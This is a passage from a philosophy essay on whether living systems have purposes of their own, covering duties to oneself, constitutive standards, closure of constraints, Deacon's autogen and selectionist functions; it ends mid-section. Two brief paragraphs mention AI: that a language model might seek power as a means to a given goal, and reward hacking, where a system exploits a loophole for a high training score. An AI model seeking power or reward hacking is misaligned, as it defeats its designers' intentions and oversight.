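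A problem arises when failing at an aim also releases one from it. Suppose that whenever the man counted a blade twice, his aim changed to counting that blade twice. Then he could never miscount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Muñoz came to think that rights against oneself are similar. A man who chooses to hit himself on the head consents to it, and so gives up the right he would otherwise have violated. Muñoz calls such rights "finkish", after the fink that cut the power in Martin's example of the live wire.

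Muñoz admits that duties of this kind give us no reason to comply with them. He holds that a reason against doing something must keep its force whether or not we do it, and a duty that disappears when we decide to break it fails this test. He compares such a duty to a promise to drive a friend home from the airport, when he knows that she would happily find another way home if he asked. The promise gives him a reason not to leave her stranded, but no reason to drive there instead of phoning her. Schofield replies that if duties to oneself are this weak, we may as well deny that they are duties.

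Other philosophers deny that we can release ourselves so easily. Kanygina (2018) argues that the reasons why we can release other people from their duties to us don't show that we can similarly release ourselves from duties to ourselves. In later work she describes Linda, a diabetic who knows the risks of eating cake but wants some and asks herself what harm a piece or two could do. Linda's guilt afterwards seems appropriate, because a weak-willed and careless decision was not enough to release her from her duty.

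A system must be able to fail at a purpose and still have it. Dispositional accounts don't allow for this because a defect usually changes the goal too, as in the case of the miscalibrated thermostat. The problem is that the system loses its standard by falling short of it, not that it supplies the standard itself, since the man in the garden does that too. An immanent account can avoid this problem if it bases the standard on something about the system that survives at least some of its failures.

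### Measuring, binding and owing

A bacterium can't consent to anything, so it can't release itself from a duty. This could help an immanent account, because a duty can outlast the power to waive it, and a bacterium might owe itself something in the same way. Daniel Kading, an early critic of Singer, pointed out that a promise to a friend to do something after the friend's death still binds, although the dead friend can't release anyone from it. But a bacterium can't demand anything either, so it seems more likely that the idea of owing doesn't apply to it.

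Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, describes the normativity of justice as "bipolar", because it essentially relates two parties. His epigraph is Leibniz's remark that "Paris is a lover, and by that very fact Helen is a loved one". Likewise, if Ann breaks her promise to Ben, then Ann is a wrongdoer and by that very fact Ben is her victim. We can also judge that Ann acted wrongly without mentioning Ben, but only the first kind of judgement implies that someone in particular has a grievance.

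A thing can therefore have three relations to a standard. It is *measurable* by a standard if we can compare it with that standard. A pebble is measurable by the shape of a perfect sphere and falls short of it, but nothing is wrong with the pebble. A standard *binds* a thing if falling short makes the thing defective or mistaken. A person *owes* it to someone to meet a standard if falling short wrongs that someone.

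A standard can bind people even when they owe nobody a duty to meet it. If a woman adds seven and five in her head and gets thirteen, she has made a mistake even if nothing depends on the answer, but she hasn't wronged anyone, including herself. So if answering to something means owing it a duty, the second premise of the argument is false, because a standard can bind a system that doesn't answer to anything.

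Aristotle evidently did not think an organism has to owe itself anything to have an end of its own. He thought that plants and animals have ends by their own nature, but he also argued that nobody can do himself an injustice. In his view, a man who kills himself suffers willingly, and nobody suffers injustice willingly, so the man wrongs his city and not himself.

On one reading, Kant made duties to oneself depend on purposes in nature. Meyer (2020), in *Natural Teleology and Kant's Duties to Oneself as an Animal Being*, discusses a passage in which Kant says that nature aims, through our animal impulses, at preserving the individual, the species and the capacity to enjoy life. Kant then lists the vices opposed to these aims, including suicide and gluttony. Meyer argues that the purposes are essential to the duties, whereas most commentators try to explain the duties without natural purposes,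 which seem out of place in a moral theory based on freedom. If Meyer is right, Kant can't also use the duties to explain the purposes, and an animal with the same impulses could have the purposes without any duties.

The weakest of the three relations may seem to be enough for saying that a heart is failing. A valve that lets blood flow backwards falls short when we compare it with one that closes. People don't blame the heart for this, even when they say that it let someone down.

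However, comparison alone is too weak, because we can compare anything with any standard. Blood leaking back through a heart valve makes a noise called a murmur, which medical students have to learn to recognise. For a teacher who needs volunteers for a class on murmurs, a healthy heart is useless and a badly leaking one is ideal. The leaking heart meets the teacher's standard but fails the cardiologist's. Most of us think the cardiologist's standard is the right one for a heart, and the teacher's is merely one that someone happens to apply to it. Something must explain this difference. If it is only that people care more about staying alive than about teaching, then the heart's standard comes from people, just as the thermostat's does.

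Even if we drop the idea that a bacterium owes its success to itself, we still have to explain what makes one standard the right one to measure it by, out of all those we could use. On an immanent account, the explanation must be something in the bacterium.

### Standards that come from a thing's kind

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that some standards, which she calls constitutive standards, apply to a thing simply because of what kind of thing it is. In her example, a house is a shelter for people to live in, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad house. If it also blocks the neighbours' view, they may have good reason to complain, but that doesn't make it worse as a house. Nobody needs a separate argument that houses ought to keep out the rain, because anyone who doubts it doesn't know what a house is.

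Mark Alznauer finds a related idea in Hegel. According to *Hegel's Theory of Normativity* (2016), evaluating something is primarily a matter of its "answerability to its own constitutive norms". Natural and spiritual things can violate their norms in categorically different ways. Hegel counts as spiritual both minds and what they make together, such as laws and states. On this view, a sick elm falls short of what it is to be an elm, so it answers to a norm without owing anything to anyone. Someone who thinks that a standard binds a system only if the system answers to something can therefore accept that the elm meets this condition, without dividing the elm into a part that owes and a part that is owed.

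A constitutive standard is also hard to escape. A house that leaks is still subject to the standard for houses. If its roof and walls fall down, the standard no longer applies, but only because there is no longer a house. Aristotle held that a dead man's hand is a hand in name only. We might similarly say that a corpse is not in poor health, since health is a standard for living bodies. A living thing that does badly could then escape its standard only by ceasing to be the kind of thing it is.

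A system can be answerable to itself only if it can do badly and still belong to its kind. If something had to do everything a healthy bacterium does to count as a bacterium, there could be no sick bacteria. An account of what a bacterium is therefore has to identify what a sick one and a healthy one have in common, and explain why the sick one is the worse of the two.

Korsgaard's larger ambition concerns people. Kantians of this kind try to derive morality from the conditions that anything must meet to act at all (Fyfe 2023, *Constructing Our Moral World*). If they succeed, morality applies to every agent, whatever that agent cares about. David Enoch raised a well-known objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He imagined someone who accepts that an agent must have a certain aim, but asks why he should be an agent when he might be just as happy as a "shmagent", which is like an agent but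 lacks the aim. Similarly, a builder told that his leaking structure hardly counts as a house can reply that he never wanted to build one.

Defenders of Korsgaard's approach answered that people can't choose whether to be agents, because choosing is already something agents do. Enoch objected that being unable to leave a game doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to play it well. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess may have no reason to care whether he wins.

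This is a serious problem for anyone who wants constitutive standards to give people reasons. It is less serious when the standards apply to a bacterium, which doesn't deliberate and so doesn't need a reason to be a bacterium. A standard could make it true that a bacterium is doing badly without giving the bacterium, or anyone else, a reason to do anything about it.

But the theorist still faces a version of Enoch's question, because everything belongs to many kinds at once. The BCG vaccine against tuberculosis contains live bacteria that have lost much of their ability to cause disease. They work well as a vaccine and poorly as pathogens, but we can't tell from either fact how well they are doing as bacteria. To say that one of these standards is the bacterium's own, we have to show that the corresponding kind is what the thing fundamentally *is*, while the others reflect what it does to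 people or what people do with it.

Korsgaard's idea gives us a standard once we know which kind matters. People settle which kind matters for a house. If the owners of a derelict mansion decided to keep it as a picturesque ruin, the holes in the roof might stop being defects. On an immanent account, a bacterium must settle which kind matters for itself, and the example of a house doesn't help explain how it could.

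### Seeming right and being right

Perhaps a system determines which standard is its own by evaluating itself, so that whatever its internal evaluator favours is right for that system. Many systems contain a comparator, a device that compares a signal with a reference value and passes on the difference. Animals have pain, hunger and taste, which push them away from some things and towards others.

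A remark of Wittgenstein's suggests why this is a mistake. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. Only the writer's own impression determines whether he has used the sign correctly. Wittgenstein concludes that if "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", then we can't talk about "right" here.

Wittgenstein was writing about whether someone could have a language that only he could understand, and philosophers still disagree about how much he showed, but the point about evaluators is simpler. If an evaluator's favouring something were enough to make it right, the evaluator could never be wrong. Adding a second evaluator to check the first wouldn't help if the second couldn't be wrong either. Wittgenstein compares such a check to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its reports are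 true.

On Kant's account, as Meyer explains it, to feel pleasure in something is to represent it as promoting one's life, and this representation can be false. Kant's example was opium, which he believed thinned the blood and made it spread quickly through the veins. This at first seemed to promote life, but he thought the drug had "sad consequences" in the end. The physiology is out of date, but the user's pleasure still misleads him about what opium does to him, which it could not do if doing well were only a matter of feeling good.

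In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives a more general account of how evaluators can go wrong. Heylighen traces values to autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing keeps producing its own components. Things are positive or negative depending on whether they help or threaten this process. An animal can't learn which is which by trying everything, because some mistakes would kill it. Natural selection has therefore given animals what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that rule out dangerous options in advance. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks even a cell's membrane is a primitive selector, because it admits food and keeps out toxins.

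These selectors are fallible. An animal may eat a poisonous fruit because it tastes sweet, and die. Its sense of taste favoured the fruit, so taste can't be the standard by which eating it was a mistake. Heylighen says that evolution has gradually added further selectors, such as the ability to see a thorn bush and foresee that stepping into it would hurt. This makes mistakes rarer, and it is a better check than repeating the same test, because sight can detect the thorns before anything hurts. But the thorns would tear the animal's skin whether or not it could foresee this.

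Heylighen contrasts organisms with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. People's feedback during training shapes how these models respond, and Heylighen counts this kind of learning as vicarious selection too. But he thinks the models have only acquired preferences, not values of their own, because they don't produce their own components and don't have to act to keep themselves going. He infers that they have no motive to seek power, but this doesn't follow, because a system may seek power as a means to a goal that someone else gave it.

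His contrast is more convincing as an account of what makes something a mistake. In reward hacking, an AI system in training finds a loophole that earns it a high score without doing what its designers intended. The system has done very well by the measure that guides its training, and the result is a failure only because the designers intended something else. The poisonous fruit, by contrast, harms the animal regardless of what anyone intended.

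Heylighen doesn't clearly separate two explanations of why eating the fruit was a mistake. One is that it stops the animal from producing and repairing its own parts. The other is that natural selection eliminates animals that regularly eat such things, and he describes an animal's instinctive values as an internal representation of demands that natural selection has imposed. These explanations usually agree, but they give different verdicts on an animal whose instincts lead it to breed once and die, since it fails to keep itself going but may leave as many offspring as any of its kind. We can't use the animal's feelings to choose between the two standards, because both allow for feelings that are mistaken. If the standard is to come from the animal and not from the history of its ancestors, it has to be based on how the animal maintains itself.

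## Self-maintaining systems as the source of their own purposes

Organisational accounts hold that a system has purposes because its parts produce and maintain the whole on which they depend. A bacterium, for example, replaces its own worn-out parts, including the ones that make the replacements, whereas a thermostat needs someone to replace its switch when it burns out. Such an account might answer both challenges, because the parts' role in maintaining the system would explain why they are there and provide a standard for how well they work.

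### Kant's tree and Hegel's elm

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant called a thing a natural purpose if it is "cause and effect of itself". His example was a tree. A tree produces other trees of its species, and it produces itself as an individual by turning the material it absorbs into wood and leaves. Its parts also depend on one another to survive. The tree produces its leaves, and it would die if it kept losing them.

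Kant set two requirements for a natural purpose. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, following the philosopher Philippe Huneman, calls them design and epigenesis. Design means that the parts exist, and have their form, only because of their relation to the whole. A watch meets this requirement. Epigenesis means that the parts produce one another, which the gears of a watch do not.

Trees seem to meet both requirements, but Kant denied that we could know anything does. He argued that a whole can't bring about its own parts unless something has an idea of it beforehand. Kreines (2012), in *Kant and Hegel on Teleology and Life*, explains why the two requirements then conflict for a purely material thing. Its parts would have to be guided by their own idea of the whole, but matter has no intentions. Any reason to think its parts organised themselves is therefore also a reason to think no idea of the whole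 guided them.

Kant left open the bare possibility that nature has some basis outside space and time that makes trees natural purposes after all, though we could never know or understand this basis. He also thought that biologists need the idea of purpose as a guide, because asking what an organ is for helps them discover how it works. Kreines compares this to a view someone could hold about free will: a free person would have to be an uncaused cause, and we can't know whether we are, but we still have to think of ourselves as free whenever we decide what to do.

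Hegel accepted that the parts of a natural purpose must be there because of their role in the whole, but he denied that anything has to represent that role in advance. He thought a living thing has members that serve one another as means and ends, takes in material from its surroundings, and reproduces. He answers the argument about time by appealing to reproduction. An elm, for example, has its leaves because of what such leaves did for earlier elms. Kreines explains this answer by distinguishing types from tokens. The word "noon" contains two tokens of one type of vowel. Similarly, this spring's leaf is a token that did nothing for any tree before it grew, but leaves of its type had long been feeding elms.

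If a Kantian required the leaf to depend on this very tree, and not just on trees of its type, that would rule out watches too. When a watchmaker cuts a gear, the watch does not yet exist, and the plan specifies only a gear of a certain type for a watch of a certain type. Kreines argues that if Kant allows a plan to connect token and type, he has no principled reason to deny that reproduction can do the same. That seems right, so Kant's argument about time does not rule out knowledge of natural purposes.

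The problem with Hegel's answer is that it moves the explanation from an organism to its ancestors. On his account, the parts of Eve, the protocell with no parents, would have no purposes, however well they kept it alive. Modern organisational accounts place the same kind of cycle within a single life, where an organism's parts in the morning help to produce its parts in the afternoon.

### From purposeless machines to concern

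Maturana and Varela, who introduced the term "autopoiesis" (self-production) in the early 1970s, called living systems "purposeless" machines and thought that purposes belonged only to an observer's descriptions. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recounts that Varela gave up this view near the end of his life. Varela's paper with Andreas Weber, published posthumously, defends intrinsic teleology.

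Hans Jonas described even the simplest life in terms of freedom and necessity. A bacterium is free of any particular atoms, because it remains the same bacterium while constantly exchanging them, but it must keep exchanging them or die. A stone keeps its atoms and doesn't have to do anything to continue existing. Jonas thought that a being whose existence depends on its own activity has a concern for continuing to exist. Weber and Varela accept this and describe organisms as subjects whose purposes follow from values they encounter "in the making of their living".

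A bacterium's existence can depend on what it does even if it does not care whether it survives. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who developed the organisational account, rely only on this dependence and reject talk of "significance" here as anthropomorphic.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raised two other problems in 2005. Weber and Varela start from purposes and values, whereas he thought a theory should start from plain descriptions of what organisms do and arrive at purposes from there. He also pointed out that self-production is all or nothing. A starving bacterium still produces itself, as a well-fed one does, so self-production alone doesn't explain why starving is worse.

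### Closure of constraints

The organisational account tries to do what Di Paolo asked for. It rests on a distinction between processes and constraints. A process is a physical or chemical change, such as a reaction or the flow of blood. A constraint affects a process without being altered by it over the time the process takes. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and is the same afterwards. Whether something is a constraint therefore depends on the time scale. Your skin controls how much heat you lose and hardly changes over an hour, but your body replaces much of it over a month, so on that longer scale the skin is itself undergoing a process.

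One constraint depends on another if the other acts on a process that produces or repairs it. Maël Montévil and Mossio used this idea in 2015 to define closure. A set of constraints is closed if every constraint in it

1. depends on at least one other constraint in the set, and
2. has at least one other constraint in the set that depends on it.

The membrane and enzymes of a bacterium are a simple case, because each depends on the other. Some of the enzymes turn food into the fatty molecules that make up the membrane. Each reaction takes a fraction of a second and leaves the enzyme unchanged, so the enzymes are constraints on the production of the membrane. Without the membrane, the enzymes and their raw materials would drift away and become too dilute to react. Enzymes also wear out, and the cell can only make new ones while the membrane keeps the necessary equipment in one place.

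The cell also needs sugar from the pond, and matter and energy constantly pass through it. But the cell doesn't make the sugar, so the sugar isn't one of its parts, although its parts can have the function of finding sugar. Mossio and Bich identify the cell's end with its own existence, and only the conditions that the cell produces and maintains belong to that end.

On this account, a constraint's function is what it contributes to maintaining the other constraints in the closed set and, through them, itself. The membrane's function is to keep the enzymes together. It also scatters a little light, but that isn't a function, because it does nothing to maintain the cell. The account also derives a standard from this dependence. The membrane ought to hold, because if it doesn't, the enzymes that maintain it will stop working and the membrane will be lost.

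This distinguishes a bacterium from a whirlpool, which Bedau needed to do but did not. Whirlpools and candle flames keep themselves going to some extent. A flame's heat, for example, melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. But Moreno and Mossio point out that in these cases a single pattern maintains itself, whereas each constraint in a cell lasts only by maintaining others. The line may not be perfectly sharp, since Mossio and Bich are willing, though reluctantly, to count flames and whirlpools as minimal cases of self-determination.

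Closure also separates a cell from a thermostat. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) contrast an ordinary artefact, whose user or designer assigns its function, with an organism, whose parts serve the system that keeps them working. They observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but that the norms have different origins. They don't think this contrast separates every organism from every possible machine. That seems right, because the definition of closure isn't limited to cells. A machine that made and replaced its own parts would satisfy it, and would then have an end of its own as well as any job its owners gave it.

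### A sugar that the bacterium cannot use

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments on what attracts the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He put a thin tube of a chemical into a suspension of bacteria and later counted how many had swum inside. The bacteria were attracted to some chemicals that they could not use as food, such as D-fucose, which closely resembles galactose, a sugar they can use. Other chemicals that they fed on did not attract them. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the chemicals themselves rather than any benefit from digesting them.

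A bacterium that swims towards D-fucose seems to be making a mistake. This is hard to explain on a dispositional account, because the bacterium is as much disposed to swim towards D-fucose as towards galactose. The organisational account can explain it without appealing to anybody's intentions. The receptor helps maintain the cell by guiding it to galactose, which feeds the cell and so allows it to make more receptors. Finding D-fucose contributes nothing to the cell's upkeep, so it is not what the receptor is for.

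But suppose a bacterium lives on some other food, and the only sugar that ever reaches its receptor is D-fucose. The receptor then never contributes to anything. If its function is what it contributes, it has no function, so we can't say it is failing to perform one. The thermostat problem, in which a defect changes the system's goal, seems to recur for the parts of a cell.

The receptor *would* contribute if galactose were present, but it would also contribute if the cell had an enzyme for digesting D-fucose, so we need a reason to consider one change and not the other. We could appeal to what such receptors did for earlier bacteria, but then the standard would come from the cell's history. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes a better suggestion from Cristian Saborido and Moreno. They hold that the structure of a part "presupposes" that the rest of the system works in a certain way, as a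 heart presupposes that the lungs are supplying oxygen. We can't determine what the receptor presupposes from its shape alone, since both sugars fit it. But the cell can make enzymes that break down galactose and none that break down D-fucose, and this fact about the present cell is a reason to connect the receptor with galactose.

This only works because the other parts are working properly. If the cell had also lost the ability to digest galactose, its receptor and its enzymes would no longer match, and nothing about the cell's present state would show which of them had gone wrong. We could still say that the mismatch doesn't help maintain the cell. So the organisational account lets us judge a part against the rest of a working system, and the whole by whether it maintains itself, but it doesn't always let us assign the fault to one part.

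### What the cycle explains

This explanation avoids circularity because the production takes place over time, as it did when the bacterium used its food to replace its receptors. Through its effect on the enzymes, the membrane at noon helps explain why there is still a membrane at one o'clock.

This account limits what an end can explain, though. López-Díaz and Gershenson stress that closure exists only over time, because the parts act, decay and get replaced at different rates. A snapshot of a cell would show a membrane and some enzymes but not that they maintain each other. If a cell has an end because it goes through a cycle of this maintenance, and one cycle takes an hour, the end can't explain what happens during the first hour, because those events are part of what having the end consists in. It can explain why the cell still has a membrane in the second hour. This answers much of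 what biologists want to know when they ask why an organism has a certain part, but not how the organism came to have it.

García-Valdecasas accepts that the organisational account explains something, but he doubts that the explanation is teleological. Following the philosopher Peter Hacker, he argues that one thing can make another possible without being there *for* that purpose. A heart is necessary for having a heart attack, for example, but that isn't what hearts are for. García-Valdecasas thinks that citing a part's effects gives only a conditional explanation, unless the effects are good for someone.

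The heart attack example doesn't count against closure, because heart attacks do nothing to maintain hearts. Van Gulick's stick, which is held in place by its own backwash, comes closer, but there are no other parts that it maintains and that maintain it in turn. García-Valdecasas can therefore press the objection only by relying on the claim that purposes require a good.

*With Kant, Beyond Kant* replies to Kant, and indirectly to this objection, by allowing more than one kind of causation. It draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who revived Aristotle's four causes and argued that one component of an organism can play several causal roles. On this view, if the enzymes bring about the membrane, and so are its efficient cause, then the membrane is a final cause of the enzymes. This inference needs to be limited to cases where the dependence is circular, because otherwise mud would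 be a final cause of the rain that produces it. An organism "depends on the whole" only in the sense that its parts depend on the entire network of interactions, so nothing has to represent the whole in advance. This is a good reply to Kant but a weaker one to García-Valdecasas, who can agree about every causal relation in the cell and still deny that calling some of them "final" makes them purposes.

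### "Otherwise it would cease to exist"

The standard is harder to defend. According to Saborido and Moreno, an organism must behave in certain ways because "otherwise it would cease to exist". But this might only describe a consequence of not behaving in those ways. An ice cube has to stay below freezing or it will cease to exist, but it hasn't failed at anything if it melts. The philosopher Luca Corti has criticised the organisational argument for norms because it depends on such counterfactuals.

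Defenders can reply that an ice cube does nothing to stay frozen, whereas a cell exists only because of what it does. As Mossio and Bich put it, "biological systems are what they do". The cell's own activity also sets the conditions it has to meet, since what the membrane must be like depends on what the enzymes need, and vice versa.

This reply solves one problem from the discussion of answerability, which was how to pick out one standard as the bacterium's own. Closure picks out the bacterium's upkeep. How good the bacterium is as a vaccine or a pathogen depends on what it does to or for people, but its upkeep doesn't. If there were no people, its membrane would still hold its enzymes together, and the bacterium would still fall apart if the membrane failed. The standard also applies to a bacterium that falls short of it, because a leaking membrane is still part of a cell that depends on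 it.

A further question is whether the standard binds the bacterium, so that a bacterium that stops maintaining itself has failed and not merely stopped. A candle flame also goes out if it stops melting wax. If we don't think a guttering flame is doing badly, it is hard to see why stopping should count as failure in a bacterium just because it has many parts that maintain one another, rather than one pattern that maintains itself. Someone could answer that failing is just not doing what keeps the system going, so a defective heart is just one that isn't doing its share to keep the patient alive. But that answer gives up the idea that the defect is bad for the patient.

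Di Paolo objected that self-production is all or nothing. He suggested that an organism must also register in some way how close it is to falling apart, and act before it does. More recent versions of the organisational account include a similar idea under the name of regulation. Leonardo Bich and others distinguish ordinary constraints from regulatory ones, which respond to particular changes by switching other constraints on or off. *E. coli*, for example, makes the enzymes for digesting lactose mainly when lactose is present and glucose, which it uses first, is absent. A regulated cell can therefore respond to a shortage before the shortage kills it. Doing well then comes in degrees, since a cell can be nearer to or further from falling apart and can have more or fewer ways of moving back to safety.

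However, the regulator can't set the standard, because it can be misled too. Molecular biologists often add a chemical called IPTG to *E. coli*. It resembles a product that the cell makes from lactose, and it turns on the lactose genes, but the cell can't digest it. The cell then uses energy and materials to make enzymes for a food that isn't there. The regulatory system is responding just as it normally does, so if this is a mistake, it is a mistake by the standard of the cell's upkeep. Regulation helps a cell meet that standard and makes success a matter of degree, but it still doesn't explain why upkeep is a standard at all.

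### Autocatalysis and the missing beneficiary

García-Valdecasas thinks the deeper problem is the attempt to derive purposes from self-organisation. His first objection is that some chemical reactions qualify as self-organising but plainly have no purposes. Suppose that molecule A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. Such an autocatalytic set produces and renews itself. Maturana and Varela did not count it as autopoietic because it has no membrane. But Varela also held that life is a matter of processes, not materials, so García-Valdecasas finds the exclusion arbitrary.

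The objection is even more awkward for closure of constraints than for autopoiesis. A, B and C are all constraints, since they speed up reactions without being used up, and each depends on another member of the set and supports another in turn. The set is therefore closed under Montévil and Mossio's conditions as they stand. But there is good reason to distinguish it from a cell, because a cell makes the membrane that holds it together, while the molecules in a laboratory do nothing to maintain the test tube that holds them. This difference is in what produces what, not just in materials, so a defender has a principled reason to require that the closed set include its own boundary. Moreno and Mossio already say that an organism's constraints together maintain at least some of its boundary conditions.

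The second objection, in which García-Valdecasas follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, is that the account never identifies a beneficiary. The new molecules of A, B and C that an autocatalytic set makes can't be what benefits, because they are not the old ones. He also rules out the set and the type of molecule, because he regards both as abstractions. He thinks the organisational account has the same gap, because it assumes without argument that closure is good for some individual. He also doubts that the account gives us an individual, since a network of mutual support may be only a collection unless some higher-order constraint unifies it.

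He has a point about individuals. Two bacteria in the same dish would together meet both conditions for closure, since every constraint in either cell depends on another and supports another. But instead of adding a higher-order constraint, we can more simply require that a chain of dependence connect every constraint in the set with every other. The bacteria then count as two systems unless they come to depend on each other, when it may be right to count them as one.

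The third objection relies on the principle of maximum entropy production, according to which a system constantly pushed away from equilibrium organises itself to use up the energy gradient driving it as fast as possible. If you swirl a full bottle and turn it upside down, the whirlpool drains the water faster and so ends sooner. García-Valdecasas concludes that self-organising processes are "specifically organised to undermine" the conditions they need, which is the opposite of what a purpose of staying in existence would require.

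Scientists disagree about how general the principle is. Even if it holds, the organisational account isn't about self-organisation in this sense. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes that its supporters avoid the word "self-organisation" because of its use in thermodynamics, and speak of self-maintenance instead. Still, one can fairly ask what stops a cell from running through its resources like the water in the bottle. Bacteria in a flask of sugar will go on dividing until they have used most of it. Some species then form spores, which use almost no energy and can survive for years. Forming spores looks like a better example of self-maintenance than the rapid growth before it, and García-Valdecasas is right that a theory of purposes should explain why.

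### Deacon's autogen

García-Valdecasas prefers Deacon's theory of teleodynamics, which centres on preventing decay. Deacon illustrates it with a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen, which combines an autocatalytic set with the kind of self-assembly that forms the protein shells of viruses, in which identical molecules lock together. Neither process has a purpose by itself. The autocatalytic set produces the shell molecules as a by-product.

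Shells then tend to form where the reactions are fastest, and they enclose the catalysts. Once a shell has closed, no new raw materials can get in, so the reactions stop before the catalysts have drifted apart. The shell stops growing too, because it has shut in the source of its molecules. The reactions and the shell's growth each make the other possible and keep it from running to exhaustion. If something breaks the shell in a place with plenty of raw materials, the reactions start again and produce new catalysts and shell molecules, which form one or more autogens like the first.

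García-Valdecasas interprets the link between the two processes as creating a higher-order constraint that neither has alone, and also creating an individual that the work is for. He uses this to explain individuality, agency and benefit together. The individual is the linked system, it acts on its own behalf when it repairs itself, and it benefits because the repair preserves its capacity to keep repairing itself.

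The autogen improves on a bare autocatalytic set because it makes its own container and limits its use of resources, much like a bacterium that forms a spore. But it doesn't clearly solve the problem of the beneficiary. The new molecules in an autocatalytic set couldn't be beneficiaries because they were not the old ones. But when a broken autogen re-forms, many of its molecules are also new, and it may have become two autogens. García-Valdecasas can reply that what survives is the relation between the processes, not the molecules. A defender of closure can say the same about a cell, and it is no longer obvious why an autocatalytic set can't survive in this way too.

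He considers the objection that teleodynamics just assumes benefit and norms. He answers that self-repair works to return the system to a target state, which he defines as the physical configuration that preserves its dispositions to repair and regulate itself. This avoids a circular definition, but it makes the beneficiary a system with a disposition to preserve that same disposition, and we still need to know why preserving it is *good* for the system. If someone breaks an autogen in clean water, its molecules drift apart and it never re-forms. We may feel that something bad has happened to it, as we don't when the bottle empties and the whirlpool stops. The account identifies a physical difference between the autogen and the whirlpool, just as closure did for the cell and the flame, but neither difference by itself explains why one of the pair can be harmed.

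### What has to continue

Another question is what a self-maintaining system has to maintain. A tadpole's regulatory system breaks down its tail and gills and replaces them with legs and lungs. If the tadpole's end were to maintain its present organisation, becoming a frog would be a kind of failure. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* replies that an organism's end can change. Bich and Derek Skillings argue that each stage of development has its own end, which is to stay viable at that stage, and that a tadpole isn't an unfinished frog. The organism has to be closed at every moment, but its parts and their functions can change. A continuous causal process linking one organisation to the next makes it one organism throughout.

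This account fits metamorphosis well and avoids explaining the tadpole by a frog that may never exist, but it makes some failures hard to recognise. In the early twentieth century, zoologists removed the thyroid glands of young tadpoles, and the tadpoles kept growing but never turned into frogs. If each stage has only the end of staying viable, a healthy giant tadpole has met its standard, yet most biologists would say its development had gone wrong. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander, normally keeps its gills and lives in water all its life, but nobody thinks it has failed to grow up. The giant tadpole and the axolotl may maintain themselves equally well, so the difference seems to be in how frogs and axolotls normally live.

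An ecological approach, which *With Kant, Beyond Kant* associates with the philosophers Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda, gives more weight to such facts. It starts from organisms pursuing ends in their surroundings and uses those ends to explain what they do, without first trying to explain the ends in terms of mechanisms. The paper finds a precedent in Hegel, who thought that mechanical explanations of life already assume purposes. On this approach, we could say that galactose matters to *E. coli* because the bacterium lives by feeding on such things, and that a tadpole has to change because frogs live partly on land. We would judge from the way an organism lives which changes count as continuing and which as going wrong.

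The organisational account could appeal to a frog's way of life, but this would create problems for it. If a way of life is only a description of what most frogs do, the giant tadpole is unusual rather than defective, like Blackman's camouflaged deer. If it includes what frogs are *trying* to do, it already contains the purposes the account is meant to explain. A frog's way of life also includes ponds, insects and dry land, which frogs do not make, so the standard for judging a frog defective would no longer be grounded in the frog alone, the way a coin's roundness is grounded in the coin. The standard would still not come from an observer or an owner, because these things matter to the frog whether or not anyone observes or uses it.

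## Purposes from makers, natural selection and observers

Even a theory that starts from a frog's own organisation may need a standard from outside the frog. Transcendent accounts place the whole source of a system's purpose outside the system. This seems to avoid both circular explanation and the problem of how a system could be held to a standard it sets for itself.

But many outside things affect a system without giving it a purpose. The Moon's gravity raises the tides, and the tides aren't for anything. To give a system a purpose, an outside source has to supply:

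1. a standard that doesn't depend on what the system actually does, so that the system can fall short of it;
2. a reason why that standard, out of all those we could apply, is the right one for this system;
3. a link by which the end helps to explain the system's behaviour or its existence;
4. an end to the regress, since a source that gets its own purposes from somewhere else only passes the question on.

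A source could do all this without making the purpose the system's own, so we have to ask about that separately.

### Makers and users

A watchmaker intends her watch to tell the time, even if the finished watch loses ten minutes a day. The standard of accurate timekeeping applies to the watch because she made it for that purpose, and her plan explains why each gear is where it is.

People can also give a purpose to something nobody made. A stone is a good or bad doorstop only while someone uses it to hold a door open. When makers and users want different things, there may be no single answer to what a thing is for. Bayer began selling aspirin as a painkiller in 1899, and many people now take small daily doses to prevent blood clots. A tablet too weak to treat a headache may be the right strength for them.

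Babcock and McShea (2021) argue in *An externalist teleology* that an object's function depends on a person's intentions. In their view, a hammer has the function of driving nails only as part of a larger system that includes someone who intends to use it. This seems too strong, because most of us would say that a hammer forgotten in an attic is still for driving nails. If so, its function comes from what its maker intended, even if nobody now intends to use it.

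The main difficulty is Hegel's regress about where the makers' own purposes come from. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that our purposes are borrowed too. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century, so they hibernate in a capsule and build a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years with nobody awake to instruct it, so it must make its own plans. Dennett thought that the robot's purposes would still derive from its builder's, however clever its plans became. Biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe organisms as machines that exist because they helped to preserve genes, so Dennett concluded that if the robot's purposes are borrowed, ours must be borrowed from natural selection.

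Conversely, if we are confident that our purposes are our own despite their origin in natural selection, perhaps the robot's purposes are its own too. An important difference is that the robot's purposes could derive from its builder's, whereas natural selection has no purposes from which ours could derive.

So the regress can end in two ways. It can end with something that has purposes it didn't get from anything else, such as a person, a bacterium or God. Or it can end with a process that has no purposes, but then we have to explain how that process can give a purpose to anything. Natural selection is the best-known candidate.

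### Functions from natural selection

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits an article that Larry Wright published in 1973 with re-orienting the debate, and treats much of the later work as a refinement of Wright's idea. Wright's formula says that the function of X is Z if and only if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

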